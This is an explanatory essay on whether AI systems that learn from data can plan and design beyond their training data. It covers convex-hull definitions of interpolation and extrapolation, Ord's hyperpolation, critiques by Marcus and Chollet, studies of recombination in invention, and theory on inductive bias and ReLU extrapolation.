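# Can AI systems that learn from data plan and design beyond what they were trained on?

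## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learning system?

A machine learning system works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Since at least the 1990s, critics have held that such systems can only fill in between the examples in their training data, and that they fail when a situation calls for a plan or design the data do not contain. Interpolation usually means answering between known points, and extrapolation means answering beyond them. Both words come from fitting curves to measurements, where they have an exact meaning, but people use them in several other senses when arguing about AI. As a result, people who seem to disagree about what these systems can do are sometimes only using the words differently.

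### How the systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the example of a network that decides whether a picture shows a cat. A picture of 28 × 28 pixels goes in as a list of 784 brightness values. Layers of simple units multiply these values by the parameters, add them up and pass the results on, and the last layer outputs a probability that the picture shows a cat. To train the network, a program repeatedly shows it pictures with known labels, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The developers then test the network on pictures they held back from training. Many different parameter settings would fit the same training pictures but give different outputs for new ones. The preferences that lead a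 learner to one of these settings are its inductive bias.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next piece throughout an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. Later stages are called post-training. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier ones came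 largely from bigger models and more data.

That shift complicates what "training data" means. In pretraining, the examples are mostly texts that people wrote, while in reinforcement learning they are the model's own attempts, some of which may be unlike anything in those texts.

### The convex hull

Suppose a program estimates rents from floor area, and its data cover flats of 40, 70 and 120 square metres. An estimate for 80 square metres is an interpolation, since 80 is a weighted average of known areas (half of 40 plus half of 120). An estimate for 200 is an extrapolation, because no weighted average of the known areas exceeds 120. The convex hull of the data points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For one variable, it is the range from the smallest value to the largest. For two, it is the polygon formed by a rubber band stretched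 around pins at the data points, and for more variables it is a many-sided solid. A system interpolates if a new input lies in the convex hull of its training inputs and extrapolates if it lies outside.

An input can lie inside the hull and still be hard to predict. *PINNferring the Hubble Function with Uncertainties* (2024) describes networks that learned the motion of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, from observations at times 0 to 2 and 7 to 8. The wide gap between times 2 and 7 is inside the hull, but a standard group of networks predicted the motion there poorly.

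Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses the affine hull to divide the cases more finely. The affine hull is the infinite line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the data span. It contains every weighted sum of the data points whose weights sum to one, even if some weights are negative or larger than one. Ord keeps "interpolation" for points in the convex hull, restricts "extrapolation" to points outside it but still in the affine hull, and calls the rest hyperpolation. If the corner pixel is black in every training image, an image with a grey corner is a case of hyperpolation, because the data never vary in that direction. Useful guesses are still possible in such cases. For example, if a lamp throws a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge on a wall, someone who sees only the wall can infer the whole cone of light, since a cone is the simplest shape with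 that slice. Infinitely many other surfaces have the same slice, so the inference depends on a preference for simple shapes, but Ord points out that interpolation and extrapolation need some such preference too. He also connects weak hyperpolation in AI with a lack of deep creativity.

### With many variables almost every input lies outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied the convex-hull definition literally in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argued that with more than about 100 variables, a new input almost never falls inside the hull of any data set that a computer could hold. By this definition, networks that classify new images well are almost always extrapolating, contrary to the usual complaint that they only interpolate.

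A point lies outside the hull exactly when it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. If floor area is the only variable, a new flat must be smaller or larger than all the training flats to lie outside. With hundreds of variables, each weighted mixture of them is also a direction, so even an ordinary flat is likely to be the most extreme yet in some mixture and fall outside the hull.

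Balestriero and his co-authors cite a 1988 theorem by the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. They write that, as d grows, one more point drawn the same way almost surely falls outside the hull of the first N if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if N is above it. The formula gives about 51 points for 20 dimensions, about 10^13 for 100, and about 10^115 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

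These figures are far too low because the 1988 theorem gives the number of points one can draw before any of them lands in the hull of the others, around 2^(d/2), rather than the number needed for the hull to cover most of the ball. By a rough calculation, the hull of 2^(d/2) points fills the ball out to about 0.71 of its radius, and that inner part holds only one part in 2^(d/2) of the volume. One of the points already drawn has probably landed there, but the next point has only about one chance in 2^(d/2) of doing so. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for points spread evenly over a ball, the hull takes in most of the volume only once N reaches roughly d^((d+1)/2). For data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the threshold is roughly e^(d/2).

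| Dimensions (d) | 2^(d/2)/d, the 2021 figure | d^((d+1)/2), even spread over a ball | e^(d/2), bell-curve data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^4 |
| 100 | 10^13 | 10^101 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 784 | 10^115 | 10^1136 | 10^170 |

All of these theorems describe what happens as d grows without limit, so the row for 20 dimensions gives only a sense of scale. The shape of the data also matters a lot. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) contrasts the ball with the cube, for which a number of points exponential in d is enough. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that a broad class of distributions needs at least exponentially many. The 2021 conclusion therefore holds despite the mistake about the theorem, and correcting the mistake makes it stronger for evenly spread data.

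Images have more structure than random points in a ball, since neighbouring pixels tend to match and most arrangements of pixels are just noise. Balestriero and his co-authors therefore ran the test on real images, using a growing patch of pixels from the centre of each one. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the size of the patch. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked whole images from two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and found that every test image lay outside the hull. None was extremely far outside, though. The most distant CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from a hull that is 13,621 units across at its widest, and random points would have been much farther away.

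One objection is that interpolation should not be measured in pixels. Many researchers hold that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. (A long thread crumpled into a box is one-dimensional in this sense, although it winds through three dimensions.) Perhaps a network learns to describe pictures by their position on the sheet and interpolates there. Balestriero and colleagues tried to answer this objection in two ways. They generated data along a one-dimensional curve and found that the number of samples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the flat space through which the curve winds. They also looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from each picture before assigning a label. Their network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, produces 512 numbers per picture. They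 picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted the test pictures that fell within the hull.

| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share cannot be higher with all 512 numbers, because dropping coordinates never moves a point out of the hull.

The result is sound as geometry, but it does not show that networks cope with the unfamiliar. The test pictures come from the same collections as the training pictures, and another handwritten 7 is not a novel situation, even if it lies outside the hull. The hull is therefore a poor measure of novelty, and Balestriero and colleagues end by asking for better geometrical definitions.

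### Distance matters more than the hull

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but denied that it settles how networks work. His simplest example has two artificial neurons that respond to a position along a line, each most strongly at a different position. A test position between two training positions is inside their hull on the line. Plotting one neuron's activity against the other's turns the stretch of line between the training positions into a curve, and the hull of the two training points is the straight segment joining the curve's ends. The test point is off that segment, so the same case now counts as extrapolation.

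He then looked for a similar low-dimensional structure in real classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last layer before the decision had 128 neurons. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those 128 activities to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuild them, then ran the original classifier's decision step on the rebuilt version. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that smaller space, the great majority of test pictures lay within the hull of the training pictures, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

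This is compatible with Yousefzadeh's results, although they seem to contradict it. He found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, even in a 64-number layer near the output of his network, and saw no sign of a manifold on which the network could be interpolating. But he measured in the flat space of the activities themselves, while an autoencoder can bend that space to flatten the manifold. A convex hull is built from straight lines, and lines that are straight in one space are curved in the other, so whether a network interpolates depends on the choice of coordinates. Freeborn similarly writes of the hull and manifold accounts that "both accounts are probably right".

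Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding, which is more relevant to novelty, is that being inside the hull made little reliable difference to accuracy. He could test this because, with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, only about half of the test pictures fell inside. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted errors much better. Pictures inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while pictures just outside but close to an example were usually classified correctly. The better networks showed this dependence more strongly, and he concludes that they do well by placing new pictures close to training pictures. That supports the critics, at least for small image classifiers of the kind he tested. He did not examine language models, and a network that writes several pages of working before it answers may behave differently.

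### Three meanings of "interpolation"

Besides its geometric meaning, "interpolation" has a technical meaning that doesn't depend on where new inputs lie. Statisticians say that a model interpolates its data when it fits every training point exactly, so that its training error is zero. The "interpolation threshold" that Freeborn describes is the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly. A model that interpolates in this sense may be useless or excellent on new inputs. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave networks random labels, so that there was no pattern to find, and the networks still fitted them perfectly. Networks of the same kind, trained on the true labels, did well on new pictures. Someone who says that a big network "just interpolates" only because it fits its training data exactly is confusing the two meanings.

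In everyday argument, "interpolation" usually has a looser meaning: a system blends or recombines examples it has already met. This is roughly what people have in mind when they repeat that "interpolation is easy, extrapolation is hard", a phrase that appears in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025). The paper also repeats advice from curve fitting to collect enough data to turn the problem into an interpolation. In this loose sense, gathering more examples can turn extrapolation into interpolation even though the task itself stays the same.

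The argument that AI cannot produce new plans and designs depends on this loose sense of interpolation. The geometric sense does not support it. Networks recognise ordinary test pictures even though these lie outside the hull of the training data in pixel space. If the hull is defined in some internal space instead, a point within it may still correspond to a picture or a plan that nobody has ever made. Defining interpolation as zero training error does not support the argument either, because training error concerns only the inputs the system was trained on.

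But if interpolation in the loose sense includes any recombination of known elements, then it includes most human invention, and a limit to interpolation would rule out little. A new proof recombines known steps of inference, and a new bridge recombines known materials and shapes. Anyone arguing for a meaningful limit must identify a kind of novelty that matters for plans and designs, and show that learned systems become unreliable as problems demand more of it.

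The hull classifies questions by their inputs, while a designer usually cares about the result. For this or a similar reason, *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?* (2023) drops the traditional definition and calls a prediction an extrapolation when the true value of the molecule's property falls outside the range in the training data. By that definition, a chemist who wants a stronger drug than any on record is extrapolating, even if the molecule is a slight variation on a familiar one. A prediction about a strange-looking molecule would not count if its strength fell within the training range.

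### How unfamiliar is an input?

Researchers often call an input "out-of-distribution" if it is unlike those that the training distribution produces, meaning the process or population from which the training examples came. This term avoids the trouble with hulls, but it has no exact boundary. Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set, such as a new photograph of a cat, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as asking a shoe classifier to find tumours in a liver scan. He also says that nobody can draw an exact line between the two. Pixel distance is a poor guide, because moving the cat across the picture changes many pixels even though the picture still shows the same cat.

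A small experiment in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows the middle ground. A network learned digits from handwriting and then met printed ones. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher where printed and handwritten digits were more alike by the network's own internal measure. Printed digits are thus neither simply inside the training distribution nor simply outside it, and the answer differs from one digit to the next. (With ten printed images per digit, the pattern is suggestive at best.)

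Anyone can repeat that kind of measurement on MNIST, because the training images are public and a computer can compare a new picture with every one of them. This is seldom possible with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, because their developers generally keep the training data secret. When such a model solves a hard problem, an outsider cannot tell whether the data contained the solution, a near copy of it in another language, or only the general method. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a problem that looks commonplace to a person may be rare in the model's training text. Even with full access to the data, researchers would still have to decide which differences count, as the example of the cat on the other side of the picture shows. Researchers who want firmer evidence can train a smaller model on data they chose themselves, or give a large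 one problems that nobody had written when its training ended.

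## Why think that learning from data cannot yield new plans and designs?

Critics have argued against learned systems in several ways over almost thirty years. Most of their arguments fit the following outline, although no critic states it in exactly this form.

1. Systems that learn from data answer reliably only near their training data.
2. New plans and designs lie far from that data.
3. Neither larger scale nor further training changes this.
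4. So such systems cannot reliably produce new plans and designs.

The conclusion follows only if "near" and "far" refer to the same kind of distance, since a new bridge made of known parts can be near the data in its parts but far from it as a whole. Because the conclusion includes the word "reliably", one good design among a thousand bad ones does not refute it unless the system can also pick out the good one.

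Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps:

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable only near the data | Theory about answers outside the data; experiments on models whose training data researchers know in full; puzzles and planning problems of an unfamiliar kind |
| 2. New designs lie far from the data | Studies of how people invent; comparisons of successful AI designs with earlier ones |
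| 3. Scale and training do not help | The same tests repeated on later models; the fate of dated predictions |
| 4. No reliable new plans or designs | New results in mathematics, science and engineering; systems that add search and checking to a learned model |

A real discovery by an AI system counts against the conclusion without showing which premise is wrong.

### Marcus and the odd numbers

The classic experiment behind premise 1 is a very small one that the psychologist Gary Marcus ran in 1997, wrote about in 1998, and describes in *Deep Learning* (2018). He trained networks to copy a number from input to output, so that 12 gives 12. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They then copied some even numbers that were not in the training data, but failed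 on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Adding units or layers made no difference.

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit was never on during training. The training method adjusts a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it, so it never adjusted the connections from that unit. The output unit for the last digit learned to stay off, because that was always right during training. In binary, 15 is 1111, and switching off the last digit gives 1110, or 14. Although 15 lies between 14 and 16 on the number line, this is a case of what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the training data never vary in the last digit.

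The even numbers fit "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end it with 0" equally well, so they do not settle which answer is right. People choose the first rule, but they have been copying things all their lives. The experiment therefore shows that a small network with no other experience has a different inductive bias from people. It can't show what a network with much broader training would do, so it supports premise 1 far better than premise 3.

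In 2018 Marcus argued that modern deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, still had the problem. One of his examples was a system that had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The system failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus also wrote that robotic systems "generally fail to generalize abstract plans well in novel environments". He argued that no training set covers how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and he thought deep learning was of little help with everyday questions like whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

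Chatbots now answer questions like these without trouble. This is evidence against the claim that deep learning could not handle them, but weaker evidence against premise 1, since the web is full of text about bicycles, salads and shirts. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other techniques rather than abandon it, and he said only that it had no general solution "as yet". Freeborn calls the belief that these systems interpolate well and extrapolate poorly a "folk-theory", but he accepts that the regularities they pick up often fail to extend far beyond the training data.

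### Chollet's prediction about software

In May 2017, François Chollet, the engineer who wrote the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras Blog. He imagined a data set of hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code that engineers had written for it. Even with this data, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the right codebase. He considered programming, long-term planning and applying the scientific method out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw at ...".

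He reasoned that a deep network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations. It can map one set of points to another if a smooth mapping exists and the training examples cover the space densely. He argued that most programs are not smooth mappings, or are too complicated to learn as one, and that even sorting a list was very hard for a network to learn. In his view, more layers and more data would help only superficially, which is almost exactly premise 3. To plan a flight to the Moon, he said, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

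Chollet's prediction about software failed. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe systems built around language models that split a programming task into parts, write and test the code, fix errors and return a solution once it meets the stated requirements. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, are sceptical about AI creativity but accept that top engineers now delegate much of their coding to such tools. Whether the tools can build any large product from a description alone, with nobody correcting them, is a harder question, but Chollet claimed that no amount of data would get a model to do the task at all.

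His reasoning seems to go wrong in two places. First, a network that writes a sorting program only has to produce the program's text, which an ordinary computer then runs, so it does not matter that sorting is awkward to represent as a smooth transformation. Second, a language model writes the code piece by piece rather than mapping the description to the code in one pass, and each step can be a smooth mapping even though the whole sequence works more like a program.

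In today's coding tools, a deep network trained by gradual adjustment of its parameters writes the code, and Chollet said that this kind of system could not do this. His essay did propose moving from plain input-to-output mappings towards programs. A defender could reply that the tools also include parts that nobody trained, such as the computer that runs the tests, but those parts do not write the code.

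This failed prediction weakens premise 3 more than premise 1. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of code, so most requests for software may now fall near the training data. If so, the models still work only near their data, but the data cover far more useful tasks than Chollet expected.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a version of the argument that can accommodate this. He wrote there that with unlimited training data developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task, so skill alone reveals little about a system's power to generalise. He distinguished three degrees of that power:

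- Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, given dense examples. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs does this.
- Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen would have it.
- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet thought that only living things had it.

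Chollet also distinguished problems that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. A program may solve a problem it hasn't encountered before just because its programmer foresaw that type of problem. Chollet built the ARC puzzles to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had seen.

This version is harder to refute, but it addresses a slightly different question, which is where a system's skill comes from. A company that wants a new warehouse design does not care whether that skill comes from cleverness or from an enormous training set. Chollet granted that measuring skill is fine if the task itself is the goal. The source of the skill matters when the system faces a situation that nobody collected data for.

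### Ord's ripple

Marcus and Chollet described what networks fail to do. Ord asked a prior question, whether anyone can hyperpolate sensibly at all. His main example starts with scientists who measure some quantity very precisely along a line and find that it follows the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

They want to know its value elsewhere on the plane, where a second coordinate, y, also varies. The 400 in the formula looks arbitrary. But it is the square of 20, and replacing it with y² gives

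f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)).

By Pythagoras's theorem, √(x² + y²) is the distance from (0, 0) to (x, y). Calling that distance r shortens the formula to cos(r), which describes circular ripples like those from a pebble dropped in a pond. The measured curve is the slice through these ripples along the line y = −20. At x = 15, for example, both formulas give cos(25), or about 0.99.

The measurements don't force this answer. Other surfaces agree with them everywhere on the line and disagree elsewhere:

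| Surface | At x = 15, y = −20 (measured) | At x = 0, y = 0 (not measured) |
|---|---|---|
| The same curve repeated for every y | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Ripples centred on x = 0, y = 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mirror-image ripples centred on x = 0, y = −40 | 0.99 | −0.67 |

Ord chooses the ripples centred on zero because their formula is the simplest. The line of measurements crosses the circles at many distances from the centre, so the measurements contain much information about how the quantity depends on distance. If the quantity had depended on y in some way unconnected with x, no number of measurements along the line would have revealed that dependence.

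As with the lamp's cone of light, the inference relies on a preference for simplicity and succeeds only if the world is simple in the right respect. Ord tried the puzzle on two colleagues. The one who did better got the circular symmetry and noticed that the slice was off-centre, but left out the square root. Ord also remarks that most people have probably seen such a curve on the wall of a pool after something fell in. That weakens any contrast between people and machines, because somebody who guesses "ripples" may be recognising a familiar pattern, which a system trained on enough physics could also do.

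A reader in an online discussion of Ord's paper objected that hyperpolation works only in the few cases where the data are a slice of something simpler, whereas interpolation has some reasonable way to fill the gaps between any set of points. Someone replied that hyperpolation also has a general method, repeating the curve unchanged in the new direction, as in the first row of the table. But that method assumes the new variable makes no difference. Ord concedes most of the objection in his paper, saying that there may be a better answer than repetition only when the whole is simpler than the slice.

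The objection seems right, and it applies to people as much as to machines. Physics has many simple laws with complicated consequences, which is why engineers can predict how an untried rocket will fly. A plan to win an election in a country with a new voting system probably can't be derived from such simple laws. Human planners are often wrong about such things too, so they run trials and adjust.

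Ord claims that generative models, which produce text, images or music, hyperpolate poorly and that this limits their creativity. In his account, such a model learns an implicit sense of quality from good examples. It can easily produce something unlike all of them, such as random pixels, but it struggles to tell which unfamiliar outputs are good because it has no similar examples to judge by. Evolution has the same difficulty and overcomes it by testing each new variant in the world.

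Ord notes an exception. Some models can turn a photograph into a short film, even though a single photograph contains no variation over time. They can do this because they were trained on whole films, each showing how a still scene continues. Ord thinks they learned this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating between those films. A system can therefore go beyond everything in the problem it is given while staying close to its training data. If a system had learned from hundreds of examples of people turning a map and a forecast into a plan, it might produce a new plan for a particular flood in this way.

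### No new results in mathematics or science?

As evidence that the limit was real, Ord pointed in September 2024 to the apparent lack of examples of foundation models (large models trained on broad data) producing new results in mathematics or science, though he called this only "suggestive". At least one possible example had already been published. Budd and Scarfe describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new solutions to the cap set problem, the question of how many points one can choose from a grid with no three in a line. In FunSearch, a language model proposed programs and a separate program scored them, so Ord's remark could be right only if he meant models working without such help.

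That reading has since become hard to defend too. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified itself. Another version of the model reached the same formula by reasoning alone and wrote a formal proof. The mathematical results of 2026 go further.

Some critics have responded by narrowing the claim. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, a popular essay built on Ord's idea, says there have been no "wholly AI-driven" discoveries, though it grants that language models have found useful mathematical results. It explains these successes as known tricks applied in new places. Franceschelli and Musolesi likewise class the physics formula as closer to extrapolation than to hyperpolation. They may be right about that case, but if critics decide only afterwards which kind of novelty a result shows, no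 result can count against their claim. For a fair test, critics would have to specify in advance what a model must produce.

### Stanley's stepping stones

Budd and Scarfe take much of their argument from the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, whose book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gave their essay its title. Stanley holds that people who aim directly at an ambitious goal usually miss it, because the steps that lead there do not look like the goal. YouTube, for instance, began as a video dating site. He recommends searching instead for whatever is new and interesting.

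His main example is Picbreeder, a website from 2007. A visitor started with a picture, looked at several slightly altered versions of it, and picked one to continue from. Each picture came from a small neural network, which the site changed in response to the choices. One series of choices led to a skull, although the people who made the early choices were not thinking about skulls. Somebody picked a symmetrical shape, and the later pictures kept the symmetry. In the final network, changing one parameter opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink.

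Stanley and his colleagues then trained a network of the same kind directly on the finished skull by the standard method. It produced an almost identical picture, but its parameters had no such tidy roles, and the researchers called its internal organisation "fractured" and "entangled". If that is typical, it would explain premise 1. Two networks can give the same outputs for all the examples even though only one is organised in a way that allows sensible changes, and standard training would tend to produce the one that isn't.

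Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison is not quite fair. A network that has to reproduce one picture does not need to learn anything general about faces, while image generators trained on very many pictures do learn useful structure. The experiment compares two ways of producing a single picture, so it provides little evidence about a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

Budd and Scarfe think that language models, including those that write out a chain of thought, recombine existing patterns with little grasp of where the ideas came from or why they work. When experts get impressive results, they often supply what the model lacks by giving precise instructions and rejecting bad answers. Budd and Scarfe call this the "supervisor illusion". They make two large exceptions. They accept that the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned from its own games with no human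 examples, explores creatively within the games it knows, and that language models paired with an outside checker have found new mathematics. They also say that AI may one day be creative, so their version of premise 3 applies only to current methods.

Skeptics care about how a system reached its result as well as the result itself, though someone who needs a bridge might care only about the result. Knowing the process helps predict what the system will do next. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by luck, for example, could not do it again. We can check whether a system succeeds reliably by studying its process or by testing it on many new problems.

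### Does invention need more than recombination?

Premise 2, that new plans and designs lie far from the data, gets less attention than the others because it sounds obvious. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three types of creativity make it easier to examine. As Franceschelli and Musolesi explain them, combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, the set of rules and habits that fixes what can be done in a field. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, which makes previously inconceivable ideas possible. Non-Euclidean geometry did this by dropping an assumption about parallel lines that mathematicians had kept for two thousand years.

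Franceschelli and Musolesi think that systems built on language models already manage combinational and exploratory creativity, and that only transformational creativity requires hyperpolation. If they are right, the argument applies only to transformational designs, and Boden did not think all new designs are transformational. Budd and Scarfe quote her view that many creative achievements explore a space without radically changing it, and that scientists win Nobel Prizes more for ingenious problem solving than for revolutions.

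Two large studies measured how much of human invention is recombination. Youn and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes the patent office gives to the technologies in each one. New codes became much rarer over time, while inventors kept producing new combinations of existing codes at a steady rate. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined which pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million scientific papers. Papers that drew mostly on very conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited.

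Both studies suggest that a lot of valuable novelty comes from new arrangements of known parts. But they measure the parts coarsely. If the patent office has a code for everything, almost any invention will look like a combination of codes, even one that contains a truly new idea. The office also revises its codes as fields develop, so a new technology may get its own code only years later. And a list of references shows what a scientist read, not what they thought of. The studies make it implausible that useful invention usually requires a new conceptual space, but they can't show how often it does.

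The line between recombining and transforming also depends on what counts as a part. Ord points out that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, yet the theory goes well beyond the ideas in the Bible. The explanation would recombine the Bible's words to express a new idea. This is a difficulty for Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument that a language model cannot transform a field because it only predicts likely text from a model of human language, since a new theory is also a sequence of familiar words. A model can also produce unlikely sequences, and the hard part is then recognising the rare good one, as Ord described.

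If recombination is enough to produce most new plans and designs, then premise 2 is false for most of them in the sense the argument needs, because their parts and the ways of joining them are close to the data. The argument would still apply to the rare inventions that change a field, and it would keep some force more generally if learned systems were bad at combining familiar things in new ways.

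In 2018 there was good reason to think that AI systems that learn from data could not plan or design beyond what they were trained on. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which the language networks of the time did well on small changes but failed badly when they had to combine known pieces systematically. A 2023 study by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, tested something closer to everyday design. It asked people and five language models how to do a job without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round bottom. The teapot was the right choice because its bottom can be traced around. Children aged three to seven chose the effective object 85% of the time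 and adults 95%. The models ranged from 8% to 75%.

The researchers concluded that such models pass on existing knowledge and do not innovate. But the best model was only ten points behind the children and 67 points ahead of the worst model. If learning from data imposed a fixed limit, systems that all learn from data would not differ that much. The models also dated from 2023. Choosing a teapot from a list of three is much easier than thinking of one unprompted.

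## What does theory say about answers outside the data?

Any finite set of data fits infinitely many rules. Suppose a learner knows only that 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4. The rule y = x² fits, but so does

y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for every number c, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the formula gives 9 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, since another extra term can vanish at the new points as well. A learner's answer at x = 3 therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as on the data, and it will be right only if that bias suits the problem. The same goes for x = 1.5, which lies between the known points.

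### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen the labels of six. If the four ways to label the other two are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one of the two right on average, even a method that always guesses against the pattern so far. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general version in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* as the result that every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples, averaged over all possible yes/no problems.

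The theorem applies to an unseen input surrounded by training examples just as it does to a remote one. It therefore doesn't prove that learning from data can't reach new situations, nor does it support the premise that learned systems are reliable only near their data. It also applies to human learners, and it assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which would mean a world without patterns.

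Goldblum and colleagues make the last point precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Almost no strings can be compressed much, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data can be compressed far more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets and saved so much space, even after counting the size of the network, that the labels could not plausibly be random.

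Networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained networks with random parameters had this bias. In another test, researchers rearranged tables of data on topics such as airline delays into pictures, and networks designed for photographs learned from them.

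A preference for simple rules comes with a guarantee. If a rule has a program of K bits and the learner has seen n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.06, so the error rate on new examples is at most six percentage points higher than in training. This is how a learner can generalize in a structured world despite the no-free-lunch theorem. But the guarantee covers only new examples from the training distribution. Outside that distribution, a simple rule may still be right, as with Ord's ripples, or it may be wrong. For example, both rules that fit Marcus's even numbers are short programs, but only one works for odd numbers.

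### Straight lines beyond the edge

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out what ReLU networks, a common type, do outside their training range. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of one unit's output is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Many kinks together can follow a curve, but nothing in training makes the output bend where there are no examples.

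Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. Within that range it can match the curve closely. At x = 1 the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 2. If the network's output continues from there at the same slope, it reaches about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. At x = 10 it gives about 19 instead of 100. More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there, but the output outside that range would still follow a straight line.

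The output of any finite ReLU network must eventually become a straight line, because the network has a limited number of kinks. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens quickly for two-layer networks in an idealised case, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. Their bound on how much the slope can still change halves each time the distance from the origin doubles. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and found that the outputs were almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. These networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots.

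If the true rule is linear, the same tendency gives the right answer at any distance. Xu and colleagues proved this for training examples that cover every direction from the origin. When one input had the same value in every training example, their networks did much worse, even on a linear rule. Marcus's networks had the same limitation, since their last input digit was always 0 in training.

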